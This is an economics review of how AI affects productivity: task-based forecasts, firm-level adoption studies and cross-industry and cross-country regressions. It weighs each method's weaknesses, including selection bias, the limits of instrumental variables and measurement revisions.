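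The model leaves out the production of AI, including trade in chips and other equipment, so it would not count what Japan earns by selling machines to foreign chip factories. As with Morikawa's national projection, the figures shouldn't simply be added to existing growth forecasts.

### The IMF's projection for Europe

Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, apply Acemoglu's formula to 31 European countries. With Acemoglu's inputs, the TFP gain is close to 0.8%, slightly more than in the United States because of Europe's mix of industries. Their preferred scenario gives 1.1%, mainly because they assume AI can help with more tasks.

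Misch and colleagues mainly add a link between wages and adoption. In European data, high wages predicted the use of AI better than digital skills or the cost of equipment, presumably because a firm saves more by automating an expensive hour of work. European wages are lower than American ones, so they lower the share of exposed tasks where AI pays from 23% to 18% on average, with higher shares in richer countries. The projected productivity gain is about 2% in Luxembourg, which has high wages and a large financial industry, and less than a quarter of that in Romania.

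These gains build up over five years, whereas Acemoglu's take ten. The formula doesn't determine how long the gain takes. Misch and colleagues chose five years because the formula holds AI's abilities and adoption fixed, which is hard to believe for a whole decade. Europe's 1.1% gain is therefore about 0.2 points a year, but it would be 0.1 over Acemoglu's ten years.

The results also vary widely with the inputs. Misch and colleagues ran 44 scenarios, combining different measures of exposure and adoption, and Norway's gain ranged from almost nothing to 5.1%. They estimate that occupational licensing rules, privacy laws and the EU's AI Act could together reduce Europe's gain by over 30%. This estimate assumes that the rules halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply, but nobody has measured how much they reduce it.

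### Large savings

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small savings, because an activity's share of the economy changes as it gets cheaper. Suppose an activity takes up 10% of spending, AI halves its cost, and people want no more of it than before. That frees 5% of spending. The activity now costs half as much, so halving its cost again frees 2.5%. A forecaster who used the original 10% share both times would count a gain of 10% instead of 7.5%. If people bought much more of the activity as it got cheaper, its share would rise and the forecaster would underestimate the gain.

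This matters less than the choice of inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, models the American economy up to 2030 and lets these shares change. It describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The shares of work in the next table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and the last column gives MIT Stone Center's results from simply multiplying the inputs.

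| Scenario for 2030 | Work done with AI | GDP gain | TFP gain in the full model | TFP gain from multiplying the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.72% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.24% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% | 13.4% | 14.4% |

Even in the extreme scenario, multiplying the inputs overstates the TFP gain by only about one percentage point. The gap could be larger in a model with other assumptions about how easily people switch between tasks, but it is tiny compared with the tenfold difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. GDP rises by more than TFP partly because firms also add equipment.

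### New products and research

The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out new products and industries, and anything AI does to speed up research, so Aghion and Bunel say their estimate of 0.68 points could be a lower bound. But they also say growth could be lower if the few large companies that dominate the data and computing power AI requires keep out new competitors, as Aghion and Bunel think the technology giants did after the digital boom.

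Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, likewise expect the long-run gains to be far larger than their own five-year figure. Bontadini and colleagues, who count AI's effect on innovation, get a much higher number than Acemoglu. Their central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk on the work. This assumes that past trends in investment in software, research and other intangible assets will broadly continue.

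Korinek and colleagues find that the research effect arrives slowly, raising labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three of their scenarios. They call their figure a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways faster research could lead to more automation. The effect is slow because AI can suggest a new material in seconds, but somebody still has to make and test it, and new ideas take years to build up. Leaving out research is therefore a more serious problem for a ten-year forecast than for a five-year one.

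### Early tools and selected tasks

Most of the experiments behind these forecasts used the AI of 2022 and 2023. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tests how much newer models help with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and finds that each year of progress in the best models cuts the time a task takes by 8%. If that continued for ten years, a task that takes an hour with AI today would take 26 minutes. The study puts these savings into Acemoglu's formula and gets a much larger national gain.

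Better performance on the same tasks can raise Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain to 2.4% at most. TFP would rise by that much (0.046 × 0.535) if AI eliminated all the labour in the 4.6% of work where Acemoglu expects firms to use it. For a larger effect, AI has to become useful, and worth paying for, in more of the economy's work.

Acemoglu's argument about hard tasks applies here too, since researchers tend to run experiments on work they can easily time and grade. The OECD team tries to allow for this by using 30%, although some studies find over 50%. That figure is cautious given the available results, but those results all come from tasks that researchers chose to study.

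Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the experts they surveyed disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Even if the experts agreed about AI's progress, they would still disagree about its economic effects.

### Assumed adoption

All of these forecasts assume a path for adoption, and Acemoglu's already looks too low. He assumes firms will use AI for 4.6% of the economy's work after ten years, but by the spring of 2026 American workers reported using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours. They also reported saving 2.2% of all hours, whereas Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of 0.046 × 0.27, or 1.2% of labour, after ten years.

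The OECD team would reply that they are forecasting the use of AI in firms' core operations, not occasional use of a chatbot. In their view, building AI into those operations is costly, and official surveys show it spreading slowly even in rich countries. Misch and colleagues similarly note that generative AI reached 100 million users within months, while the telephone took decades, but that the number of users doesn't show how many tasks they use it for.

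The American figures are also potential gains. If little of the saved time turns into output, Acemoglu's forecast could turn out to be about right even though people use AI far more than he assumed.

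## Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Task-based forecasts have to assume how much work firms will do with AI and how much they will save on that work. Economists can avoid both assumptions by studying firms that already use AI. Their estimates range from a 4% gain in labour productivity to a substantial loss. One reason for the spread is that researchers differ in how they handle selection, the tendency of firms that were already more productive to adopt AI first.

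### Selection and three ways to deal with it

Suppose a country has 100 firms. Half are well run and produce $60 an hour, and the other half produce $40. AI has no effect on productivity, but 40 of the well-run firms buy it, and so do 10 of the others. The 50 adopters then produce an average of $56 an hour and the 50 non-adopters $44. The adopters are 27% more productive only because well-run firms were more likely to buy AI.

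Real firms show the same tendency. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that British firms with higher output per worker, more employees and higher pay were more likely to use AI. Selection can also work the other way. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no consistent link between how deeply large American companies have adopted AI and their revenue per employee. One explanation it offers is that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

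One remedy is to compare how adopters and non-adopters change over time. In the example, adopters were $12 ahead both before and after they bought AI, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026) applies this method to Italy, where about 10% of firms used AI in 2024, and finds that adoption raised labour productivity and profitability. The method fails if adopters were already improving faster. If productivity grows by 3% a year in well-run firms and 1% in the others, with or without AI, average growth is 2.6% among adopters and 1.4% among non-adopters. The 1.2-point difference then looks like an effect of AI.

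Researchers can also match each adopter with a similar firm that hasn't adopted AI. If they compare well-run firms only with other well-run firms, the false gain in the example disappears. But they can match firms only on what they can observe. Company accounts show sales and debt, but not how good the managers are or whether they are about to reorganise the business. Matching also shrinks the sample. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) identified 2,756 listed companies around the world that had permanently adopted AI, but its matched comparison covers only 1,296 of them.

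The third remedy is an instrument, something that changes whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection with its productivity. Suppose a software company picks some towns at random and opens sales offices there. In those towns 40% of firms adopt AI, compared with 20% elsewhere, and average productivity is 0.8% higher. The extra 20% of firms must account for the whole difference, so AI raised their productivity by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4%.

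The same division magnifies mistakes. If the company preferred towns where firms were already 0.4% more productive, then 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 percentage points of the estimated 4% have nothing to do with AI. The estimate also covers only firms that adopted AI because of the sales office, and firms that would have bought it anyway may gain more or less.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues ask executives how AI has affected their own firms, which avoids comparing one firm with another. Morikawa takes a similar approach with workers in Japan. Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, in surveys run by the central banks of Britain and Germany, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and Australia's Macquarie University.

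| Country | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no productivity effect, past three years | Average effect, past three years | Expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 0.24–0.29% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 0.24–0.29% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.24–0.29% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 0.29% | 1.4% |

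These figures come from the revised March 2026 paper. In the February abstract, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that "over 80%" of firms had seen no impact on employment or productivity, so the number varies between accounts of the survey.

Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a loss of more than 5% to a gain of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues count a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of firms expect a small gain and 12% a large one, so the average expected gain is 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 = 1.5% before losses are counted. The few firms that expect a loss bring it down to 1.4%. Most of the expected gain therefore comes from the 12% of firms that expect a large one, and the average depends on what those firms mean by "more than 5%". If they typically mean 10%, the average is 1.7%.

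The four-country average also weights each country by the number of firms that answered. About 2,500 firms answered in Germany and only about 1,000 in the United States, a much larger economy. Weighting the countries by the size of their economies would bring the expected gain closer to the American 2.3%.

Productivity here means the volume of sales per employee. Executives expect AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so much of the expected increase in productivity comes from having fewer employees.

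The small effect so far is hard to reconcile with what workers report. In late 2025, American workers said that AI was saving them 2.0% of all working hours, but American executives put the productivity gain at less than 0.3%. Some of the time saved may not have led to more output. Executives may also have missed small gains. If AI raised a firm's sales per employee by 1% over three years, the ordinary ups and downs of business would probably hide it, and the executive would report no impact. If all of the 89% of firms that reported no impact had in fact gained 1%, the true average would be about 1.2%.

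Yotzov and colleagues show that executives on the American and British panels are good at predicting their own sales and employment a year ahead. This suggests they take the survey seriously, but predicting the effects of a new technology over three years is a different skill, and they have no track record in it yet. Their expectations are also rising. British executives expected a three-year gain of 1.5% in early 2025 and 1.9% by the end of the year.

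### A 4% gain in Europe

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI raises an adopter's labour productivity by a much larger 4%, with no effect on employment in the short run. They link company accounts to a European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, leaving out financial companies. Medium and large firms gain most and are also more likely to use AI. Among firms with more than 250 employees, 45% use it, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49.

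Aldasoro and colleagues base their estimate on an instrumental variable. They match each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector that also resemble it in innovation, investment, management and finance. They then use the share of those American firms that have adopted AI to predict whether the European firm has. If 60% of the American firms that resemble one Spanish toolmaker use AI, but only 30% of those that resemble another do, the calculation treats the first toolmaker as more exposed to AI, whether or not it uses AI itself.

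Aldasoro and colleagues argue that American firms face different regulations and institutions, so their choices about AI reflect the technology rather than conditions in Europe. If Spain subsidised both AI and new machinery, anyone simply comparing Spanish firms would attribute some of the machinery's effect to AI. Using data on American firms avoids this problem because Spanish subsidies do not affect how many of them use AI.

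The argument is weaker for differences between the firms themselves. The two Spanish toolmakers have different American counterparts only because they differ in size, innovation, management or finance, and any of these could affect productivity without AI. A well-managed toolmaker has well-managed American counterparts, which probably use more AI, so the estimated effect of AI may include the benefits of good management. Controls for country, sector, year and the firm's finances should remove some of this bias, but probably not all.

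Aldasoro and colleagues also show that the matched American and European firms are almost identical on observed characteristics. This doesn't solve the problem, because the more closely the American firms resemble the Spanish toolmaker, the more likely they are to share its other advantages. The sample also has only 800 American firms to divide by sector, size and other characteristics, so some of the adoption rates must come from a handful of companies.

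*AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of companies that hire AI specialists from one another, also uses the behaviour of similar firms as an instrument. It checks the instrument by testing whether it predicts output in companies that have never made such a hire. The instrument shouldn't predict output there, because those companies have no AI effect for it to work through. The equivalent check in Europe would be to test whether firms without AI are more productive when their American counterparts use a lot of it. If they are, the instrument reflects something besides AI.

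The survey also asks about "big data analytics and AI" together, so some of the 4% may come from older software for analysing data.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening because employment didn't fall. But that is equally consistent with higher TFP, and only data on the firms' investment can show which explanation is right. If it is capital deepening, the gain in TFP is well below 4%, and part of the extra output has to pay for the new equipment.

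The European study is good evidence that firms using AI are more productive than their finances, sector and country would predict. Its 4% estimate is more likely to overstate AI's own effect on productivity than to understate it.

### Small, late gains in Ireland

Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, combine the first two remedies using Irish data from 2013 to 2024. They match adopters with similar non-adopters, then estimate how far the two groups' productivity diverges at successive intervals after adoption. On average, they find small gains that arrive late and soon fade, a pattern that a single before-and-after average would obscure.

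A firm's gain from AI may fade because the firm stops using the tool, because the tool stops helping, or because competition forces the firm to pass its savings on to customers. In the last case, the country still benefits. A translation agency that halves its costs and then halves its prices may have no more revenue per employee than before, but its customers are better off, and the lower prices should appear in the national statistics as higher real output.

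Firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security had larger, quicker and more persistent gains. So did firms with software that automates office routines or helps people make decisions. However, a researcher who tests many uses will find a few that look good by chance, and firms that buy AI for a definite purpose may simply be better managed. Still, the average plausibly hides large differences between uses. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, points out that one firm may have many AI applications, some bought and some built, for different purposes. Of the 44 recent firm studies Castellacci reviewed, only four recorded what the AI was for.

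### Losses before gains in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds that productivity falls at first when manufacturers adopt AI. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and combined it with records of the plants' performance up to 2022. A typical example of the AI is a camera system that learns to spot defects in finished products, and most of it is not chatbots. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. The share is far lower after adjusting for how intensively they used it.

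McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI had lower productivity. After they controlled for many other differences, including other digital technology, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use (roughly the usual distance between a plant and the average) was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. The loss is more credible because better firms tend to adopt AI first, which would be expected to make AI's effect look better than it is.

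When McElheran and colleagues used an instrument, the estimated productivity loss grew to about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and the researchers don't consider it representative of digitally advanced plants that would have adopted AI anyway. Even for the plants it covers, a loss of nearly half their productivity is hard to believe. Instruments magnify small errors, as in the example of the sales offices, so the 1.33% estimate is safer.

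The loss appears to reflect disruption at the plants. Those that used AI accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Younger plants lost less TFP than older ones, where about half of the loss was connected with managers abandoning structured practices, like those used in "lean" production, that had previously worked well for them.

The results are better over a longer period. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater use of AI was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. The early loss and later growth fit the productivity J-curve.

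McElheran and colleagues don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts or when the gains exceed the losses. They also measure the later growth only among plants that survived. Suppose 100 equal plants adopt AI, five of them close, and the other 95 each end up producing 2% more. Researchers who looked only at the survivors would measure a 2% gain, even though the original group's total output had fallen by about 3%.

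### Why the results differ

| Study | Firms | What counts as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Four countries, most industries | Anything from chatbots to robots | +0.29% over three years, averaged over all firms |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU, non-financial | Big data analytics and AI | +4% for adopters |
| Siedschlag and Duran | Ireland, 2013–2024 | AI, also broken down by purpose | Small, delayed and short-lived gains |
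| McElheran and colleagues | US factories, 2017–2022 | Industrial AI | −1.33% TFP at first, faster growth later |

The 0.29% and 4% figures differ partly because the executives' average includes firms without AI, whereas the European figure covers only adopters. If the whole 0.29% came from the 69% of firms that use AI, those firms gained 0.42% on average, which is still only about a tenth of the European estimate.

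The surveys also set very different thresholds for using AI. A firm in the executive survey counts as a user if it drafts text with a chatbot, and many such firms would have gained little so far. The wording of the question matters even within one country. Castellacci cites American research in which 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in some business function. A broad definition includes more light users, which lowers the average gain per user. The rest of the gap could come from gains the executives overlooked and from selection that the European instrument failed to remove.

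The American losses are easier to reconcile with the European gains. A factory that installs machine vision may have to rearrange its production line, while an office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. Survey timing also matters because the disruption comes soon after adoption and the benefits come later, which is consistent with the Irish delay. Firm size probably plays a part too, since the American data include many small plants and the European gains are concentrated in medium and large firms.

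AI has changed since the American data end. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search 340,361 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, for evidence that a company was actually using AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it had mentioned such use in two consecutive quarters. Before the release of ChatGPT, revenue per employee grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the firms they were matched with. Afterwards it grew 1.6 points faster, while employment grew 0.7 points more slowly.

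This fits the idea that generative AI produces gains sooner than earlier kinds of AI, but the evidence is weak. The margin of error for the later gain runs from about −0.1 to 3.3 points. The two estimates also draw on partly different companies, with early adopters supplying most of the first and later adopters much of the second. And executives have an interest in making AI sound important when they talk to investors.

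### From a firm's gain to a country's

Even if the 4% is right, Europe's productivity has not risen by 4%, because most firms don't use AI. If adopters gain and nobody else is affected, the calculation is:

**national gain = adopters' share of output × average gain among adopters**

If adopters produce 35% of Europe's output, a 4% gain for each of them raises the total by 0.35 × 4% = 1.4%. If large firms, 45% of which use AI, produced all of Europe's output, the total would still rise by only 1.8%.

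The gain among adopters should be weighted by their share of output rather than their share of all firms. Yotzov and colleagues cite an official American survey from February 2024 in which the 5% of businesses that used AI employed 9% of workers. A 4% gain among adopters would be worth 0.2% to the country if weighted by the number of businesses and nearly 0.4% if weighted by employment. By December 2025, 18% of businesses in the same survey used AI, which would raise the national gain to 0.7% even before allowing for their size.

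Multiplying the 4% gain by the share of firms that use AI is valid only if both figures define using AI in the same way. In the executive survey, 78% of American firms use AI, but many of them use it far more lightly than the firms for which Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the gain. Multiplying these two figures, which gives 3.1%, would therefore be a mistake.

The formula also assumes that an adopter's gains do not reduce other firms' output. Suppose a country has two courier firms with equal staff, and each delivers 100 parcels a day. One starts using AI to plan routes and find customers, and delivers 110 parcels with the same staff. Four of the extra ten parcels are new business, but the other six come from its rival, which now delivers 94 and keeps all its workers.

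The country's deliveries have risen from 200 to 204, a gain of 2%. The formula gives a national gain of 5%, because the adopter's productivity has risen by 10% and it had half the market. A researcher who compares the two firms' changes overstates the gain even more. The adopter is up 10% and its rival is down 6%, so AI appears to have raised productivity by 16%.

How much of this loss is permanent depends on whether the rival's spare workers find equally productive jobs elsewhere. If the rival cuts its staff by 6% and all of those workers find such jobs, the country recovers the equivalent of the six lost parcels and the gain is 5% after all. The effect of the 0.7% cut in employment that executives expect depends on the same thing.

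Some uses of AI are more likely than others to take sales from rivals. Marketing is an obvious candidate, and it is one of the uses with the largest gains in Ireland. An AI tool that persuades people to switch insurers raises the winning insurer's revenue per employee without producing more insurance, whereas one that halves the time needed to settle a claim reduces the work involved.

Comparisons between firms understate AI's effect when non-adopters also benefit from it. A manufacturer may pay less for parts because its supplier uses AI, or copy a better method from a competitor. McElheran and colleagues find that plants without AI were about 40% more productive if they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere. Like the 44% loss, this figure is an instrumental-variable estimate and is too large to take literally, but it suggests that AI can benefit plants other than the one that adopts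 it. Figures for whole industries include both these benefits and the rivals' losses, so a parcel that moves from one courier to another leaves the industry's total unchanged.

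## Comparing industries and countries

Finance can grow faster than construction, and Denmark faster than Greece, for many reasons besides AI. If AI raises productivity, growth should have picked up most in industries whose work suits AI, in countries that are ready to use it, so economists look for that pattern.

### How the comparison works

Suppose finance grows by 5% and construction by 2% in a well-prepared country, while finance grows by 3% and construction by 1% in a poorly prepared one. Finance outgrows construction by three percentage points in the first country and by two in the second. The one-point difference is the estimated effect of having work exposed to AI in a prepared country.

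With many countries and industries, economists make the same comparison with a regression:

**industry's growth in a country = β × (industry's exposure × country's preparedness) + γ × industry's share of the economy + industry effect + country effect + remainder**

In symbols, for industry j in country c:

g_cj = β(E_j × P_c) + γs_cj + λ_j + τ_c + ε_cj

The country effect τ removes anything that changes growth equally in all of a country's industries, such as a recession. The industry effect λ removes anything that changes an industry's growth equally in all countries, such as a worldwide rise in demand for software. The share term s allows for slower growth in industries that already make up much of an economy. The remainder ε contains everything else. If β is positive, greater preparedness is associated with faster growth in exposed industries relative to others.

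Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales used this design in 1998 to test whether industries that depend on outside finance grow faster in countries with developed financial markets.

The design also removes any effect of AI that an industry shares across countries. If AI added a percentage point to the growth of finance in every country, the industry effect would absorb it and β would be zero. A positive β can therefore suggest that AI changed which industries grew fastest, but it doesn't measure the gain for a whole country.

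### Fifty-six economies in 2023

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) apply the design to 16 industries in 56 economies in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. They look at the growth of real value added from 2022 to 2023, the first year after ChatGPT came out.

The figures for each industry's exposure to AI come from American data and are assumed to be the same in every country. Finance, education and information score highest, and farming, transport and construction lowest. The measure of each country's preparedness is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index, which runs from 0 to 1 and adds up scores for four areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The median is 0.71 in advanced economies and 0.54 in emerging ones.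 Nepal scores 0.35 and Singapore 0.80.

The estimate of β is 3.04, with preparedness measured in standard deviations. An industry at the 90th percentile of exposure scores 6.351, and one at the 10th scores 5.695. The more exposed industry's growth lead should therefore be 3.04 × (6.351 − 5.695), or 2.0 percentage points, larger in a country that is one standard deviation better prepared. For example, if the lead is one point in one country, it should be about three points in the better-prepared country. The margin of error around the 2.0-point estimate is wide, from about 0.2 to 3.8 points.

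Gambacorta and colleagues also report separate gains of 16.5 and 18.5 points for the two industries. Only the difference between these numbers can be interpreted, because the country effect absorbs any effect of preparedness that all industries share.

The result holds in several checks. Each of the four parts of the preparedness index gives a similar estimate on its own, between 2.5 and 3.1. Adding the number of robots per worker, in case older kinds of automation explain the pattern, changes β only to 3.14. That check is rough, because the robot data covered only seven of the 16 industries and some of the gaps were filled with predictions based on national income and internet use.

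They then calculate how much a one-standard-deviation rise in preparedness would add to each country's growth, given its mix of industries. Cambodia would gain least. The average advanced economy would gain about 0.6 points more than Cambodia, and the average emerging economy about 0.4 points more. Luxembourg and Hong Kong would gain most because of their large financial industries. These figures are differences from Cambodia under a hypothetical rise in preparedness, not estimates of what AI has already added to growth.

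Value added is also not productivity, and Gambacorta and colleagues don't separate extra output per worker from extra workers.

The timing is a bigger problem. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that the share of European firms using AI was roughly stable from 2021 to 2023 and has more than doubled since. Many of the 56 economies are European. It is hard to see how a technology that few firms had yet adopted could have changed growth by two points in a single year, so something other than AI probably explains at least part of the estimate.

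### From preparedness to actual use

A country that is prepared for AI may still not use it much. *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, an article by Davis published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in July 2026, uses a measure of AI use instead of preparedness. For the United States and each of the larger EU countries, Davis fits a line relating industries' exposure to AI to their recent productivity growth. A steep upward line means that productivity has grown much faster in the more exposed industries. Davis then compares each line's slope with how much working-age people in that country use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

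The slope between exposure and productivity growth is steeper in countries where people use Claude more. At the end of 2025, use per person was 3.69 times the world average in the United States, 2.66 times in France and 1.79 times in Germany. Productivity has grown slowly in the exposed industries of Germany and Spain, where people use Claude relatively little. The American slope is about what the pattern in the other countries would predict. Exposure and productivity growth are not correlated in the EU as a whole.

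Davis warns that this is a correlation and that other causes of productivity growth may accompany AI use. But the article ends by suggesting that high AI use "is leading to" fast growth in exposed American industries, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The index also counts only one company's product, so a country where most people prefer ChatGPT appears to use little AI. And it measures use at the end of 2025, after most of the growth it is supposed to explain.

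Bick and colleagues have better data for Europe, because an official survey records the share of firms using AI in each industry of each country. Their regression uses this share, instead of exposure multiplied by preparedness, and compares it with growth in output per worker in ten industries across 29 countries (the EU members, Norway and Serbia). The table shows how much faster productivity grew each year, in percentage points, where the share of firms using AI in 2025 was 10 percentage points higher.

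| Period | All data | Without extreme values | Without utilities | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.3* | 0.2* | 0.1* | 0.2* |
| 2019–2024 | 1.0 | 0.7* | 0.5* | 0.6* |
| 2022–2024 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

Since 2022, productivity has grown faster in industries with more AI, whichever data are left out. But excluding extreme values cuts the estimate of 2.6 points by more than half, so 1.1 to 1.5 points is a safer range. For the period from 2019, only one of the four versions of the estimate is statistically significant.

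For the United States, Bick and colleagues have only one observation per industry, so they can't include country and industry effects and instead subtract each industry's growth rate in 2015–2019 from its later growth. The correlation between workers' use of AI and this change in growth is 0.49 from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, and 0.46 from late 2022. An industry where 10% more of the workers use AI gained an extra 2.9% in productivity over the shorter period. The European figures since 2022 add up to between 2.2% and 5.2% over two years.

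These associations are too large to be the effect of AI alone. If the share of an industry's firms using AI rises by 10 percentage points and this makes the whole industry 2.2 to 5.2% more productive, each new adopter must have gained 22 to 52%, assuming that adopters are of average size and no other firms benefit. Even if adopters are twice the average size, they must have gained 11 to 26%. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate a gain of 4% for European firms, and even that is probably too high.

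Comparing the United States with Europe gives a similar mismatch. In surveys by Bick and colleagues in early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. From this 11-point gap and their American estimate, they calculate that AI could account for 3.2 points of extra American productivity growth since 2022. Workers' reported time savings imply a much smaller effect, since Americans report saving 2.3% of all working hours and Europeans 1.4%, a difference of 0.9 points.

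Firms may gain in ways their workers don't notice, but it seems more likely that the industries using the most AI were also doing well for other reasons. Bick and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the faster growth.

### No such pattern in Korea

Suh, Oh and Yoon, who found no link between time saved and work done in their survey of Korean workers, repeat the American calculation for Korean industries. The correlation between AI use and productivity growth relative to the 2015–2019 trend is 0.11 from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, but −0.10 if measured from the end of 2022. They suggest that Korean industries are still at an early stage of adoption, or that something prevents them from turning AI use into output.

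The Korean comparison covers only 16 industries, too few to clearly contradict the American result. Its measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.6, a range that includes the American 0.49. A single unusual industry can also shift the result. For example, foreign orders for memory chips can raise output per worker in Korean manufacturing however little AI its factories use. The Korean figures show that the American pattern is not universal, but they can't establish that AI has had no effect.

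### National trends in Korea and Britain

Suh, Oh and Yoon plot South Korea's output per hour since 2010 and also find no significant change in its trend in the three years after ChatGPT's release. They put the upper limit of AI's effect at 1.0% by mid-2025, or about 0.4 points a year, which could be too small to see in the national figures.

Britain's figures are harder to interpret because its statisticians have changed how they count hours. The old method relied on the hours people reported in a household survey. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that this method overestimated average hours by a growing amount and so underestimated productivity growth. On 17 November 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) adopted a new headline measure that combines several sources. The table uses Taylor's figures for the period before the pandemic and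 ONS (2026) figures for the period since.

| Growth of British output per hour | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2019 | 0.7% a year | 1.3% a year |
| 2019 to July–September 2026 | about 0.5% a year | about 1.2% a year |

By either method, British productivity has grown slightly more slowly since 2019 than it did before the pandemic. But on the new measure, output per hour rose by 4.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 2.5% in the year after that. Output per worker, which depends less on how statisticians count hours, rose by 1.6% and then 2.0%. The claim that British productivity shows no break is therefore true of the period since 2019 as a whole, but doubtful for the last two years.

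Factors other than AI could explain the recent growth. Hours worked fell by 0.5% in the latest year while output rose by 2.0%. *The boom in the denominator* (Du, 2026), written before the new figures came out, cites an estimate that 77% of the earlier improvement came from slower growth in hours and the rest from faster growth in output. Du points out that productivity can rise without any firm improving, if weak firms close and their staff move to stronger ones. In 2024, 14% of British firms closed, and 12.6% were new.

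AI may still have contributed. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that administrative services, information and communication, and professional services added most to growth in the latest quarter, and cite a suggestion in the Financial Times that AI adoption is part of the reason. The last two are among the industries most exposed to AI. But these figures measure output, not output per hour, and the ONS doesn't plan to publish productivity by industry using the new method until March 2027.

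The British revision also shows how easily measurement errors can hide an effect of AI's likely size. The time savings that British workers reported to Bick and colleagues amounted to 1.8% of all working hours. If all of that time became output over the three years after ChatGPT's release, it would add 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The revised method raised measured growth in the 2010s by the same amount.

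### Were exposed industries already growing faster?

The industry effect removes an industry's long-standing lead in growth only if that lead was the same in every country. Suppose software was growing unusually fast in Sweden well before 2022, and Swedish software firms later adopted a lot of AI. The regression would attribute some of the growth from that earlier trend to AI.

Bick and colleagues test for this by running their regression on 2015–2019, before generative AI was in wide use. The association is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, as expected if there was no earlier lead. However, the margin of error allows for an earlier lead of up to about one percentage point a year. A lead that large could explain all of the 2019–2024 result and much of the 2022–2024 result.

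Gambacorta and colleagues do not report such a test on earlier years, though it would be a natural one to run. If generative AI is the cause, exposure multiplied by preparedness should have no effect on growth in 2018, for example. Davis gives no slopes for those years either. The American and Korean calculations subtract each industry's earlier trend, which works only if that trend would have continued through the pandemic without AI.

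Growth could also lead to adoption. A consulting industry that did well in 2023 has more money to spend on AI in 2024. Bick and colleagues compare growth up to 2024 with adoption in 2025, so their results could partly reflect this effect. The BIS study is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the kind of work an industry does and slow-changing features of a country. The European adoption survey goes back to 2021, so economists could also check whether an industry's productivity sped up after its use of AI rose. Bick and colleagues have not reported that test.

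### The pandemic and remote work

Finance, information and professional services are highly exposed to AI, and they are also easy to do from home. If remote work raised productivity in these industries after 2020, and raised it most in countries with good internet connections, the result would look just like an effect of AI.

The recovery from the pandemic can mislead in the same way. Hotels and restaurants have little exposure to AI. If they rebounded more strongly in 2023 in less-prepared countries, for instance because those countries reopened later, exposed industries there would look weak by comparison. The regression would then give a positive β even if AI had no effect.

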